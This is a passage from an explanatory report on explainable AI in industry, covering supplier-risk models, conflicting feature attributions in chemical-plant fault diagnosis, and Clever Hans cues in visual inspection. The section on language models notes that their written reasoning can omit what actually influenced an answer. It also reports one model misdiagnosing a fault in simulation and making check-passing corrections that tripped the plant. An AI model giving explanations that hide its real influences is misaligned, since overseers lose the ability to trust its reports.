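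The opposing claim is that readable models miss patterns that opaque ones find. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes a qualified version of this claim about generalised additive models, which give each factor its own curve and add up the results, so a person can see what each factor contributes. These models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on many factors acting together, as when a tight tolerance adds cost only for long titanium parts in small batches. But they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small.

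### A test on aerospace deliveries

Baryannis, Dani and Antoniou (2019), in *Predicting Supply Chain Risks Using Machine Learning*, tried to measure the loss in a real supply chain. They had records of about 500,000 deliveries to an aerospace supplier between 2011 and 2016, and reported results for the company that made the most deliveries (36,677). About 14% of these arrived four or more working days late.

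They compared a support vector machine (SVM), an opaque method that draws a complicated boundary between late deliveries and the rest, with two decision trees, one of unrestricted size and one limited to six questions per delivery and 13 end points. The table gives results on 7,336 held-back deliveries, of which 1,012 were late. For each model, it shows the version that had the best F1 score before any rebalancing of the training data. The F1 score balances missed late deliveries against false alarms.

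| Model | Late deliveries caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 774 | 183 |
| Full tree (2,401 nodes) | 816 | 171 |
| Small tree (25 nodes) | 737 | 344 |

The small tree missed 37 more late deliveries than the SVM and raised 161 more false alarms. The full tree made fewer errors of both kinds than the SVM, so the small tree's extra errors came from shrinking the tree rather than from using one. But the full tree has 2,401 nodes, which is too many for anyone to read.

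Baryannis and colleagues put the loss at between 5% and 37%, depending on the measure. The 37% is for average precision, which averages the share of correct warnings over different cut-offs for calling a delivery late. It compares 0.851 for the SVM with 0.533 for the small tree, but the two numbers don't seem to have been calculated the same way. The tree's 0.533 matches the published counts if it was calculated from yes-or-no outputs. The same calculation gives about 0.55 for that SVM, so its 0.851 apparently comes from ranking the deliveries by a continuous score. The best SVM result calculated the same way as the tree's is 0.651, which reduces the loss to about 18%.

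The 5% refers to recall, the share of late deliveries caught, which doesn't account for false alarms. The SVM in that comparison caught 46 more late deliveries than the small tree but also raised 1,678 more false alarms.

Rudin warns that anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model, and that objection applies here because Baryannis and colleagues tried only one small tree size. She also criticises CART, the 1984 method behind these trees, because it picks its questions one at a time without searching for the best small tree. A better search or a few more end points might have recovered some of the loss.

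The small tree is also harder to read than it looks, because the team rescaled each delivery record before training so that the squares of its numbers added up to 1. A threshold in the tree therefore stands for different numbers of days in different records. The team translated a threshold of 0.0022 as 21 days and one of 0.3887 as about a year, but if 0.0022 meant 21 days everywhere, 0.3887 would mean about ten years. A planner who took "21 days" from the tree as a working rule would not be following the model. Decision trees do not need this rescaling, so the team could have left the dates in days.

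### Newer readable models

A company choosing a model now has better options than a clipped tree, such as the explainable boosting machine. This additive model learns its curves by boosting small trees and adds a heat map for each of the most important pairs of factors. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting package. In the supplier-price case, a heat map of supplier against complexity could show buyers that complexity matters for B's parts.

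*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting quantities such as prices. No method was reliably best on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a delivery will be late. The study did not include opaque models, so it can help a company choose among readable methods but doesn't show how much accuracy the company might lose by using one.

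Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, did compare their additive model with opaque ones. It ranked in the top third on a large tabular benchmark, against 29 methods for predicting quantities and 32 for classification. They also report that additive structure helps when new data differ from the training data, as they would if the company began buying an unfamiliar kind of part. These results are good, but the team was testing its own model, and Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons published with a new method can unintentionally favour it.

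Neither benchmark is specific to industry, and the industrial studies do not establish how much accuracy is lost. Arıkan and colleagues compare three gradient boosting packages with one another. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses explainable boosting machines to control wind farms. It proposes training the most accurate version first and then letting experts prune or extend it, even though the final model may be less accurate.

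The purchasing department would do best to measure how much accuracy a simpler model would lose on its own quotes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one and then to something more complex, and checking at each step how much the predictions improve. If the boosted model's average error is 10% and the additive model's is 11%, a buyer can judge whether reducing the error by one percentage point justifies using a model they can't interpret.

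### When experienced staff disagree with the model

A more accurate model would not have settled the disagreement with the procurement officer. Brintrup and colleagues do not say whether the officer changed their mind. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) describe similar disagreements at an American e-commerce and media company. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews.

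One team used a gradient boosted model and a random forest to predict which customers would cancel a service. Only about 20% of the customers flagged by the first model, and 30% of those flagged by the second, actually cancelled. One business analyst had hoped for 80% or 90%. The analysts still called the results useful within minutes of seeing them, because the list of important factors included some they already watched.

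One analyst asked why a factor that the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that it had perhaps become less important over time because the business already focused on it. The analysts agreed to a pilot.

The manager's reply may have been right, and it could apply to legacy parts too. If buyers already bargain harder over those, the records may show no premium. But the reply can explain away any result, because the model looks right if an expected factor tops the list, and the business is assumed to have dealt with the factor already if it is missing. A fair test would have been to train the model on records from before the business began to focus on that factor, if the records went back far enough.

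In another project, a data scientist used a neural network to predict which loan applicants had credit scores above 500. He reached 76% accuracy, but only after deleting the applicants with scores from 476 to 525, who were the hardest to classify. The business staff did not like the numbers, could not follow his explanation of the model, and would not agree even to a pilot.

A model that was wrong about most of the customers it flagged got a trial, while one that was right about three quarters of the time was refused a pilot. The tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but a familiar-looking list seems to have mattered more than accuracy. Refusing the pilot was probably a mistake, since a small trial would have shown the staff more about the model than an explanation could.

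Experienced people were more useful when they knew something the data scientist did not. The same data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants for loans aimed at people with poor credit earned over $5,000 a month. He took these figures for errors and wanted to fix them, but senior colleagues stopped him because people on good salaries can have heavy debts or a past bankruptcy.

The procurement officer may know this kind of thing about suppliers, and the company can test it. The company could first agree with the officer how large a price difference would count, then ask the same suppliers to quote for thirty legacy parts and thirty similar current ones. If the legacy quotes are higher by at least that much, the company should budget for the premium, even if legacy status ranks last among the model's factors.

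## Fault diagnosis in a chemical plant when explanations disagree

An operator in a chemical plant may have only a few hours to find out why a reactor is drifting from normal operation. A model can name the fault, and a feature attribution can list the sensors that contributed most to the diagnosis. But two attribution methods may list different sensors for the same diagnosis, and the operator then has to decide where to look.

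Researchers often study this problem on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that Downs and Vogel introduced in 1993. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists its five main units as a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a vapour-liquid separator and a stripper. The plant has 41 measurements, such as temperatures and pressures, and 12 variables that the control system can adjust, most of them valves. The standard list of 20 faults includes the loss of a feed, changes in cooling water temperature and sticking valves. Researchers trigger the faults deliberately, so they usually know the true cause and can compare an explanation with it.

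The control system makes causes harder to find. If the reactor gets too warm, a controller opens the cooling valve, and the temperature may return almost to normal while the valve stays in an unusual position. The most unusual reading can then be some distance from the fault.

### Two explanations of the same diagnoses

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, used SHAP and integrated gradients to explain the diagnoses of an LSTM, a neural network that reads measurements in sequence and retains information from earlier ones. They averaged the resulting scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began.

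The two methods mostly picked the same sensors, and some of these matched the known cause closely. When the plant lost its supply of reactant A, both methods picked the valve that controls that feed. They differed on faults 8, 12, 18 and 20. The study analyses in detail fault 11, where it reports agreement, and fault 8, where the methods disagree. The network recognised each of these faults with 99% accuracy.

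| Fault and true cause | Top scores, integrated gradients | Top scores, SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 11: reactor cooling water arrives at a varying temperature | Cooling water flow 5.01, reactor temperature 4.34, cooling water outlet temperature 2.11 | Reactor temperature 5.74, cooling water flow 4.00, cooling water outlet temperature 0.65 |
| 8: the composition of one feed stream varies | Reactor cooling water outlet temperature 6.37, reactor cooling water flow 1.62 | Compressor work 5.04, separator cooling water outlet temperature 2.28 |

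The scores appear to be standardised so that zero is the average over all 53 variables. For fault 11, the two methods selected the same three variables but ranked the top two in opposite orders. Neither method could have identified the cause, because the plant has no sensor for the temperature of the incoming water.

For fault 8, Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP was more informative because the sensors it picked departed further from normal, and they expect departures to be largest near the root cause. However, the size of a sensor's departure doesn't show whether the network used that sensor. The study also classifies fault 8 as affecting the reactor indirectly. By that standard, integrated gradients did better, since it picked the reactor's cooling system while SHAP picked the compressor and separator.

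Neither method gave a high score to the measured amounts of A, B and C in the reactor feed, although the fault changes the proportions of those chemicals. The network can still be right 99% of the time because it only has to recognise the fault's symptoms. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) criticises attribution methods in general for often confusing symptoms with causes.

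### From the alarm to the operator's action

Suppose fault 11 starts during a night shift. The temperature of the incoming cooling water begins to vary, the reactor warms up and an alarm sounds. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a version of the plant in which a safety interlock shuts everything down if the reactor reaches 175 °C.

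The network reports fault 11, and the attribution lists the reactor temperature, the cooling water flow and the cooling water outlet temperature. This narrows the search from five units to one cooling system. But Gravanis and colleagues found that the same three variables were important for reactor faults in general, including a sticking cooling valve (fault 14). If the network has mistaken fault 14 for fault 11, the list will probably look much the same.

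The operator therefore sends a technician to measure the temperature of the incoming water and check whether the valve moves when the controller sends a signal. Meanwhile, the operator cuts production so the reaction gives off less heat. If the water temperature is swinging, the problem is in the water supply. If it is steady but the valve responds late, the maintenance team has to free the valve.

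With fault 8, an operator who trusted the SHAP list would have sent the technician to a compressor that was working properly. Mistakes like this could also lead operators to stop using the software. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, write that operators will switch a system off at the first incident if it gives false output that they cannot explain. Both work in research at ABB, which supplies industrial automation, but they offer no figures for how often this happens.

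### How integrated gradients works

Integrated gradients compares the current readings with a baseline, a reference set of readings such as those from normal operation. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose the baseline.
2. Move all the readings together from the baseline to their current values, in many small steps.
3. At each step, measure how quickly the model's score changes when one reading changes and the others stay fixed. This rate is the gradient for that reading.
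4. For each reading, average the gradients along the path and multiply by the reading's total change.

Suppose a model scores a reactor fault as V × (T² + 2), where T is how many degrees the reactor is above its normal temperature and V is how many units the cooling valve is open beyond its normal position. If the reactor is 3 degrees too warm and the valve is 2 units too far open, the score is 2 × (9 + 2) = 22. At the baseline, T and V are both zero, so the score is zero.

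The gradient for temperature averages 4 along the path, so temperature gets 4 × 3 = 12 points. The gradient for the valve averages 5, so the valve gets 5 × 2 = 10 points. The total is 22 points, and temperature ranks first.

Shapley values give a different answer for the same model and baseline. The score is 0 with temperature alone, 4 with the valve alone and 22 with both. Averaging over the two orders of adding them gives temperature 9 points and the valve 13, so the valve ranks first. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The results differ because integrated gradients raises both readings gradually and together, while the Shapley calculation raises them one at a time, each in a single step.

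Layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method, works backwards from the network's output. It divides each unit's score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a score of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get scores of 6 and 2. Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, applied this method to the Tennessee Eastman process and found that 24 of 52 variables mattered most for detecting faults accurately.

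### Baselines and correlated sensors

The baseline can change a ranking as much as the method can. In the example above, suppose the engineer compares the readings with a hot summer's day, when the valve is normally 2 units further open. The score at this baseline is 4. The valve is at its baseline position, so it gets no points, and temperature gets all 18 points of the difference. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give this result, but it would mislead an engineer who thought the comparison was with an average day.

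Gravanis and colleagues do not state which reference readings they used as a baseline, so a reader cannot tell how much of the disagreement over fault 8 comes from the methods and how much from those readings.

Correlated sensors cause a problem that a better baseline does not solve. Suppose a reactor has two thermometers, A and B, that always agree. One network might learn to rely on A and another on B, with equal accuracy. Accurate explanations of the two networks would then rank different thermometers first. If the plant retrains its model, the ranking may reverse even though nothing in the plant has changed.

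*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this. It assumes that when two inputs are correlated, some models rely more on the first and others, equally good, rely more on the second. No ranking can then match every model, stay the same across all of them and order every pair of inputs.

In the simulated plant, the cooling water flow responds to the reactor temperature, so the order of those two variables in the ranking for fault 11 probably means little. An engineer could report such closely linked sensors as a group instead of ranking them. A group label such as "reactor cooling system" is less precise than a ranked list, but less likely to change when someone retrains the network.

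### The disagreement problem and its limits

Disagreements like the one over fault 8 are common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed reported encountering conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare operators conflicting lists, but methods can agree and still miss the cause, as they did on fault 11.

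*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) raises a more basic concern, which applies even when there is only one explanation. Its result covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and the explanation of the sum of two models equals the sum of their explanations. The result also assumes that the model comes from a flexible class, such as large neural networks.

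For example, two models might each compute a fault score from one thermometer. Both give a score of 0 at the baseline of 0 degrees above normal and 20 at the current reading of 10 degrees above normal. Model A's score rises by 2 per degree, while model B's rises to 30 at 5 degrees and then falls by 2 per degree. Temperature is the only input, so the explanation attributes all 20 points to it in both models. Yet one more degree would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B.

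Bilodeau and colleagues prove that someone who has only the attribution scores can do no better than random guessing at questions like this one. The result does not apply to an engineer who can run the model again at 11 degrees and see whether the model's score rises or falls.

### Checking explanations by altering the data

The usual reply to these criticisms is that engineers can test an explanation by altering the inputs it ranks highly. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025) did this for crimping in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*. Crimping squeezes a metal terminal around the end of a stranded wire to make an electrical connection. The team made 1,617 crimps, some with missing strands or insulation caught in the terminal, and used a sensor to record the force during each one.

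A random forest classified 95.9% of 324 held-out crimps correctly, but it classified 4 of 163 defective ones as good. The team then calculated SHAP values for the 500 points on each force curve and averaged them over four phases. The tool lines up the terminal in the centring phase, bends the metal around the wire in rolling in, squeezes them together in compression, and lets go in springback.

The team checked the SHAP values by altering one or more phases in every curve, training a new model on the altered data and measuring how much accuracy it lost. They trained 42 new models, using different combinations of phases and three ways of altering them. The table shows the results of altering one phase at a time, next to the SHAP values for missing strands. Each total is the published average multiplied by the number of points in the phase.

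| Phase | Points | Average SHAP value per point | Total for the phase | Accuracy after altering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | 75 | 0.0008 | 0.06 | 94.8–95.4% |
| Rolling in | 75 | 0.0020 | 0.15 | 95.4% |
| Compression | 195 | 0.0017 | 0.33 | 86.1% |
| Springback | 155 | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 95.4% |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the test confirms the SHAP results, because altering the compression phase reduced performance by far the most. However, they had identified the rolling-in phase as the most important for detecting missing strands, and altering it caused only about two more errors in 324 crimps.

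Averaging causes much of this conflict. Compression has more than twice as many points as rolling in, so its total is higher even though its average is lower. The totals also fit the judgement of two process experts. Both gave compression the top rating of 3 for missing strands, while one gave rolling in a 0 and the other gave it a 1. An operator who saw only the averages would have looked at the wrong part of the curve first.

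Retraining also limits what the test can show. A new model may find the same information in another phase, so a small loss of accuracy means that the removed phase is replaceable, but the original model may still have relied on it. Testing the original model without retraining avoids this problem, but a curve with a stretch of zeros in the middle is unlike any in its training data, and the model may make errors for that reason alone.

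In *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jutte and Odyurt (2026) reduce this second problem by filling the gaps with pieces of real training data instead of zeros. Their network classified a small computer as running normally, having no fan or getting too little voltage, based on the electric current the computer drew. They split the signal into five components that a person can recognise, such as its steady levels and its peaks, and calculated SHAP values for each.

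The steady levels had the most influence. Many errors occurred where the levels of normal runs overlapped with those of runs without a fan. Jutte and Odyurt guessed that a longer stretch of signal would help because it could include several levels. Increasing the length from 100 to 400 points raised accuracy from 83.78% to 92.3%.

This is a good example of what Robbins meant by using an explanation to generate hypotheses. But the test data came from only six recordings, and simply trying several lengths might have led to the same improvement.

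Engineers can also score explanations against known faults in a simulated plant. Before seeing any explanations, they should list the sensors that would count as a correct answer for each fault, and then count how often those sensors rank near the top. Gravanis and colleagues argued for SHAP on fault 8 after seeing the results, and that case can count as a success for either method, depending on the standard. A real plant could use this method with past faults whose causes its maintenance team has confirmed.

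### Explanations written by language models

An operator given a ranked list of sensors must still work out what they have in common. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for this step. The tool, designed for the Tennessee Eastman process, first uses principal component analysis to learn how the plant's variables normally move together and flag departures from that pattern. It then identifies the variables that contribute most to the departure, and the language model writes an explanation. If those variables are only symptoms, a fluent explanation may still sound like an account of the cause.

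In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) took a safer approach at Argonne National Laboratory. Physics-based models of the plant's components produce the diagnosis, and the language model only explains it. An engineer can check the explanation against the physics, but somebody has to build and maintain the physics-based models.

In more recent systems, language models make the diagnosis themselves. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, found that this worked best when the models received summary statistics instead of raw sensor readings. The models wrote detailed, readable justifications, but their predictions were often poorly calibrated when faults recurred.

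In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested whether language models make good use of a diagnosis from a specialist model. Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process from a numerical summary of each run. Kim then gave them the same summary plus one sentence giving the diagnosis of a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical classifier.

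| Source of the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |

The specialist's diagnosis improved the language models' answers, but the plant would have done better to use the specialist alone. The language model still gave a wrong answer in 140 of the 295 cases where it was initially wrong and the specialist was right. A wrong diagnosis turned a right answer into a wrong one much less often, in 15 of 99 cases. Telling the models to weigh the two sources and not defer to either did not help, and their accuracy was 76.1%.

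Kim chose the specialist partly because it made enough errors to study, so the gap may differ with other specialists. The result still gives plants good reason to compare any such combination with the specialist on its own, and to show operators the specialist's diagnosis directly.

A language model's written reasoning may not record how the model reached its answer, because the reasoning is also generated text and can leave out something that influenced the answer. In all five of Kim's datasets, added diagnoses overturned some correct answers. A written explanation could omit that influence, but Kim scored only the diagnoses, so the study does not show how often this happens.

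Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, went further and let language models act on their diagnoses in the simulated plant. The models could choose only from a fixed set of actions, such as changing a controller's target within limits or switching on a protective control loop engineers had already built. Software checked each proposal, partly by simulating what would happen next. Restricting the models' actions also helps with a danger Tan and Hoffmann describe, in which an operator asks a generative system how to run the plant in a more profitable but unsafe way.

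In one run, a pressure alarm sounded 2.9 hours after the start. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, diagnosed a change in the composition of the reactants, switched on the loops that correct it and cut production. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas it shut down after about six with the basic control system alone. With its reasoning effort set to high, the model avoided a shutdown in all 39 test runs, while the basic controls failed in 15.

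Those successes are weaker evidence for the diagnoses than they seem. A simple table of rules that responded to alarms also prevented the shutdowns, yet it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs. The language model named the right cause at some point in all 15, but it had up to 12 attempts per run, and only one had to be correct.

A wrong diagnosis could still shut the plant down. With its reasoning effort set to low, Claude Sonnet 5 misdiagnosed a change in the reactants as a sticking valve. It made a series of corrections that all passed the software's checks, until the liquid in the stripper rose too high and the plant tripped. The checks tested each action separately, using a simulation that did not include the actual disturbance. In a real plant, a technician could have checked whether the valve was stuck.

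## Visual inspection that is right for the wrong reason

The fault diagnosis models in the simulated plant learned from examples of each fault. A factory that inspects parts by camera often cannot collect such examples, because defects are rare and a new one may look unlike any before it. The factory can instead train an anomaly detector only on images of good parts and use it to flag parts that look different.

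Such a detector can flag the right parts for a reason unrelated to their defects. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals that had nothing to do with the sums. The detector relies on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available images but has no stable connection to it. The cue may disappear when the factory changes a lamp, a tray or a piece of software.

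### Scoring a part by its distance from good ones

A simple detector compares each new image, pixel by pixel, with stored images of good parts. It squares the differences, adds them up and uses the total for the closest stored images as the part's score. If the score is above a threshold, the detector flags the part.

Suppose each image has 100 pixels. A good part never matches a stored image exactly, because cameras add random noise. If noise changes every pixel by 1, a good part scores 100. A scratched part might differ by 4 in five pixels and by 1 in the other 95, so it scores 5 × 16 + 95 = 175. A threshold of 140 separates the two correctly, although more than half of the scratched part's score comes from noise.

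PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, uses a network already trained on other images to describe each small patch of a picture. It stores the descriptions of patches from good parts and scores a new part by its most unusual patch. Noise spread thinly over the whole picture should therefore affect the score less.

### What a better picture exposed

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested both kinds of detector on MVTec AD, a public set of industrial images covering 15 product categories. A version titled *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The team's pixel-based detector, D2Neighbors, had F1 scores above 0.9 for bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, so they concentrated on those five categories.

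The team used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each D2Neighbors score among the pixels. Most of the score came from the defect, but a noticeable part came from the background. The team also divided the scores by frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across an image, while high frequencies are abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, such as fine texture and noise. The background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies.

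To test whether this mattered, the team changed how the software shrank the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels. The original method kept only one pixel from each small area, which preserved the noise. The new method blended neighbouring pixels, which gave a smoother, better picture, but D2Neighbors then missed 26% of defects instead of 4%.

In the 100-pixel example, if smoothing halves the squared difference in each background pixel, the scratched part's score falls from 175 to about 128. That is below the threshold, so the detector passes the part even though the scratch is as visible as before.

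The table gives the average F1 scores. The repair was a blur layer, which removes high frequencies before the detector makes its comparison.

| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | New resizing with blur layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | Not reported |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | Not reported |
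| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

In the first three rows, as in the example, the detector depends less on noise the more it emphasises large differences. The scratch accounts for 17% of the scratched part's score if the detector adds plain differences, 46% if it squares them and 93% if it raises them to the fourth power.

The blur layer also slightly improved both repaired detectors on the original images. Blurring is riskier when inspecting for hairline cracks, because a thin crack is itself a high-frequency feature that blurring could hide. The plant could instead reset the threshold. In the example, good parts now score 50, so a threshold of 90 would work. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the detector itself, because otherwise someone has to make a new correction for each use and each change in conditions.

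Noise is an odd example of a Clever Hans cue. The new resizing lowered the scores of all the parts, so the noise does not seem to have distinguished the defective ones. The fault is more like that of a scale zeroed with a box on it, which reads too low once the box is removed.

The F1 scores are also less impressive than they look. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists 503 standard test images for these five categories, 403 of which show defects. A detector that flagged every part would have an average F1 of about 0.88. If the team used those images, an F1 of 0.92 with 4% of defects missed implies that D2Neighbors also flagged roughly half of the good parts. The increase in missed defects is therefore better evidence of the fault than the fall in F1.

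### Tests that can reveal a spurious cue

Engineers usually test a detector on images they held back from training. These images come from the same camera and software as the training images, so they contain the same cues. Suppose a plant photographs good castings on grey trays and defective ones on blue trays. A detector trained on the good castings could flag every blue tray and get a perfect score on the held-out images. But it would pass a cracked casting on a grey tray.

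Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, measured how misleading a test can be when its images share a spurious correlation with the training data. They trained a network to sort artificial images by the brightness of a square, using data in which the brightness of the background nearly always indicated the same class. The network was 97.5% accurate on validation images with the same link between square and background, but only 51.1% accurate on a test set without that link, about the same as guessing.

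To find a cue that a model wrongly relies on, engineers have to break the cue's link with the right answer, for example by changing the light or the camera. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 8,000 images for this purpose, including test images taken under changed lighting. Even the best detectors tested averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they outline defects.

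That figure does not measure the effect of lighting alone, because the new set also has harder products, such as transparent and overlapping objects. *SPARC* (2026) gives the same warning about PatchCore, whose score on a similar measure falls from 92.7% on the old set to 53.8% on the new one.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing two versions of one detector on the same product categories under regular and changed light. Under one of the lighting changes, the first version lost 5.1 percentage points on telling good parts from defective ones, and the second lost 1.7. But the second version lost more on outlining the defects, 9.3 points compared with 4.3 for the first. A plant that only needs to reject bad parts would prefer the second version, while one that repairs them might prefer the first.

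Engineers can also change the background. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaces the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 points, and their ranking sometimes changed. Random textures are harsher than anything a factory is likely to use, but a plant can run a milder test by photographing one casting on both trays. A change in the score would show that the detector is using the tray.

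A third approach is to test defects and cues separately. An engineer could photograph a deliberately scratched spare casting on a grey tray, then a good casting on a blue tray. The detector should flag the first and pass the second. A real scratch is a better test than one pasted into the image, because pasting may leave an edge that the detector can pick up.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure how much a model relies on the planted cue. They add the cue to images that lack it and count how often the model switches to the answer associated with the cue. They treat a model as relying on the cue if it switches more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switches less than 10% of the time for every cue they test.

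All of these tests depend on someone thinking of what to change. Few engineers would think to change the resizing software, although they should test changes to every step between the lamp and the model.

### Whether explanations find hidden cues

Explanations could, in principle, reveal cues that nobody has thought of. For example, the frequency analysis by Kauffmann and colleagues pointed to high frequencies, and the change in resizing then confirmed the problem. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), compared heat maps with outlines of the actual defects and found that every detector it examined was sometimes right for the wrong reason.

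Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also work for people who do not know what the cue is. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to medical X-rays and photographs of dogs, and trained models that relied on these cues. Heat maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but none of the heat map methods reliably revealed the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that did not use it, so an engineer could repair a sound model unnecessarily.

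The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heat map, even when the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. Only the group that received both the warning and an explanation called TCAV rejected these models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV scores how much a model responds to a named concept, such as stripes.

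TCAV did worse in *Hide and Seek* (2026), which planted shortcuts of increasing strength in two image datasets. TCAV's scores had no statistically significant relationship with shortcut strength in either dataset.

Delzer and Bender tried to automate the search by grouping similar heat maps, hoping that images sharing a cue would end up together. They could not get usable groups for four of their nine datasets. Some of the others needed so much tuning that the researchers doubt someone who did not already know the cue could repeat the result.

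Some findings are more favourable to explanation methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that certain methods may detect unknown cues. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), maps increasingly highlighted a planted patch as it became more common in the training images, but anyone looking at the maps could see the patch. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that inspecting heat maps assumes people can see the cue, which is a poor assumption when the cue is noise or a slight blur.

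Explanations therefore do not reliably find spurious cues. A suspicious heat map is a good reason to run one of the tests above, but a detector may be unsound even when its heat map covers only the defect. Another attribution method might also highlight something else, as happened with the chemical plant's sensors.

### What a flag is worth when defects are rare

A detector that responds only to real defects can still give inconclusive evidence. Suppose 1 part in 1,000 is defective, and the detector catches 95% of defective parts but flags 2% of good ones. The table shows what it would flag in a batch of 100,000 parts and in a test set with the same mix as the five MVTec categories.

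| | Defective parts flagged | Good parts flagged | Share of flagged parts that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory batch (100 defective, 99,900 good) | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Test set (403 defective, 100 good) | 383 | 2 | 99.5% |

The detector has the same error rates in both rows. A flag is nearly conclusive in the test set because most parts there are defective. In the factory, more than 95% of flagged parts are good, so scrapping them all would be wasteful.

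The plant can learn more when a part isn't flagged, since only about 1 unflagged part in 20,000 is defective. To make the flags more informative, it has to reduce false alarms. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of good parts, about half of the flagged parts would be defective. The plant could instead recheck every flagged part.

### Who checks the flagged parts

*Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Product Inspection in Manufacturing (ID3)*, a 2023 case study by the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a second check of this kind. A German factory that makes circuit breakers and industrial switches uses X-rays to inspect solder joints that are hard to see. An automated test first flags possible errors. An AI system then uses the X-ray images and earlier data to classify each one as a real error or a false alarm.

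If the system rates an error as likely, a worker tests the part at a separate station and confirms or dismisses the result. If it rates a false alarm as likely, nobody tests the part by hand. The factory introduced the system to spare workers these checks, which take a long time and a lot of concentration.

Suppose that, in the invented batch, the AI system keeps 95% of the real defects among the 2,093 flagged parts and 2% of the false alarms. The worker then tests only about 130 parts, and about 69% of them are defective. But the system also dismisses about five defective parts. The first test had already missed five, so the number of defective parts that escape roughly doubles.

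The worker would notice if the system kept too many good parts but would never see the defective ones it dismissed. Employees said that they spent less time at the screen and that errors had fallen. But the study draws on at most five interviews and gives no error rates, so it cannot show how many defects the system lets through.

The factory could find out by sending a random sample of dismissed parts to the worker, but this would be slow. In the invented batch, a sample of 100 would have a more than three in four chance of containing no defective parts. Adding parts with known solder faults to the line would give an answer sooner, and formal detection trials for welds use the same idea.

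The factory should also repeat the test after software updates. It tells operators about major changes in advance, but waits until afterwards to tell them about basic updates that do not directly affect them. A new method of resizing images could easily count as a basic update.

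## Engine-life forecasts and how far their numbers can be trusted

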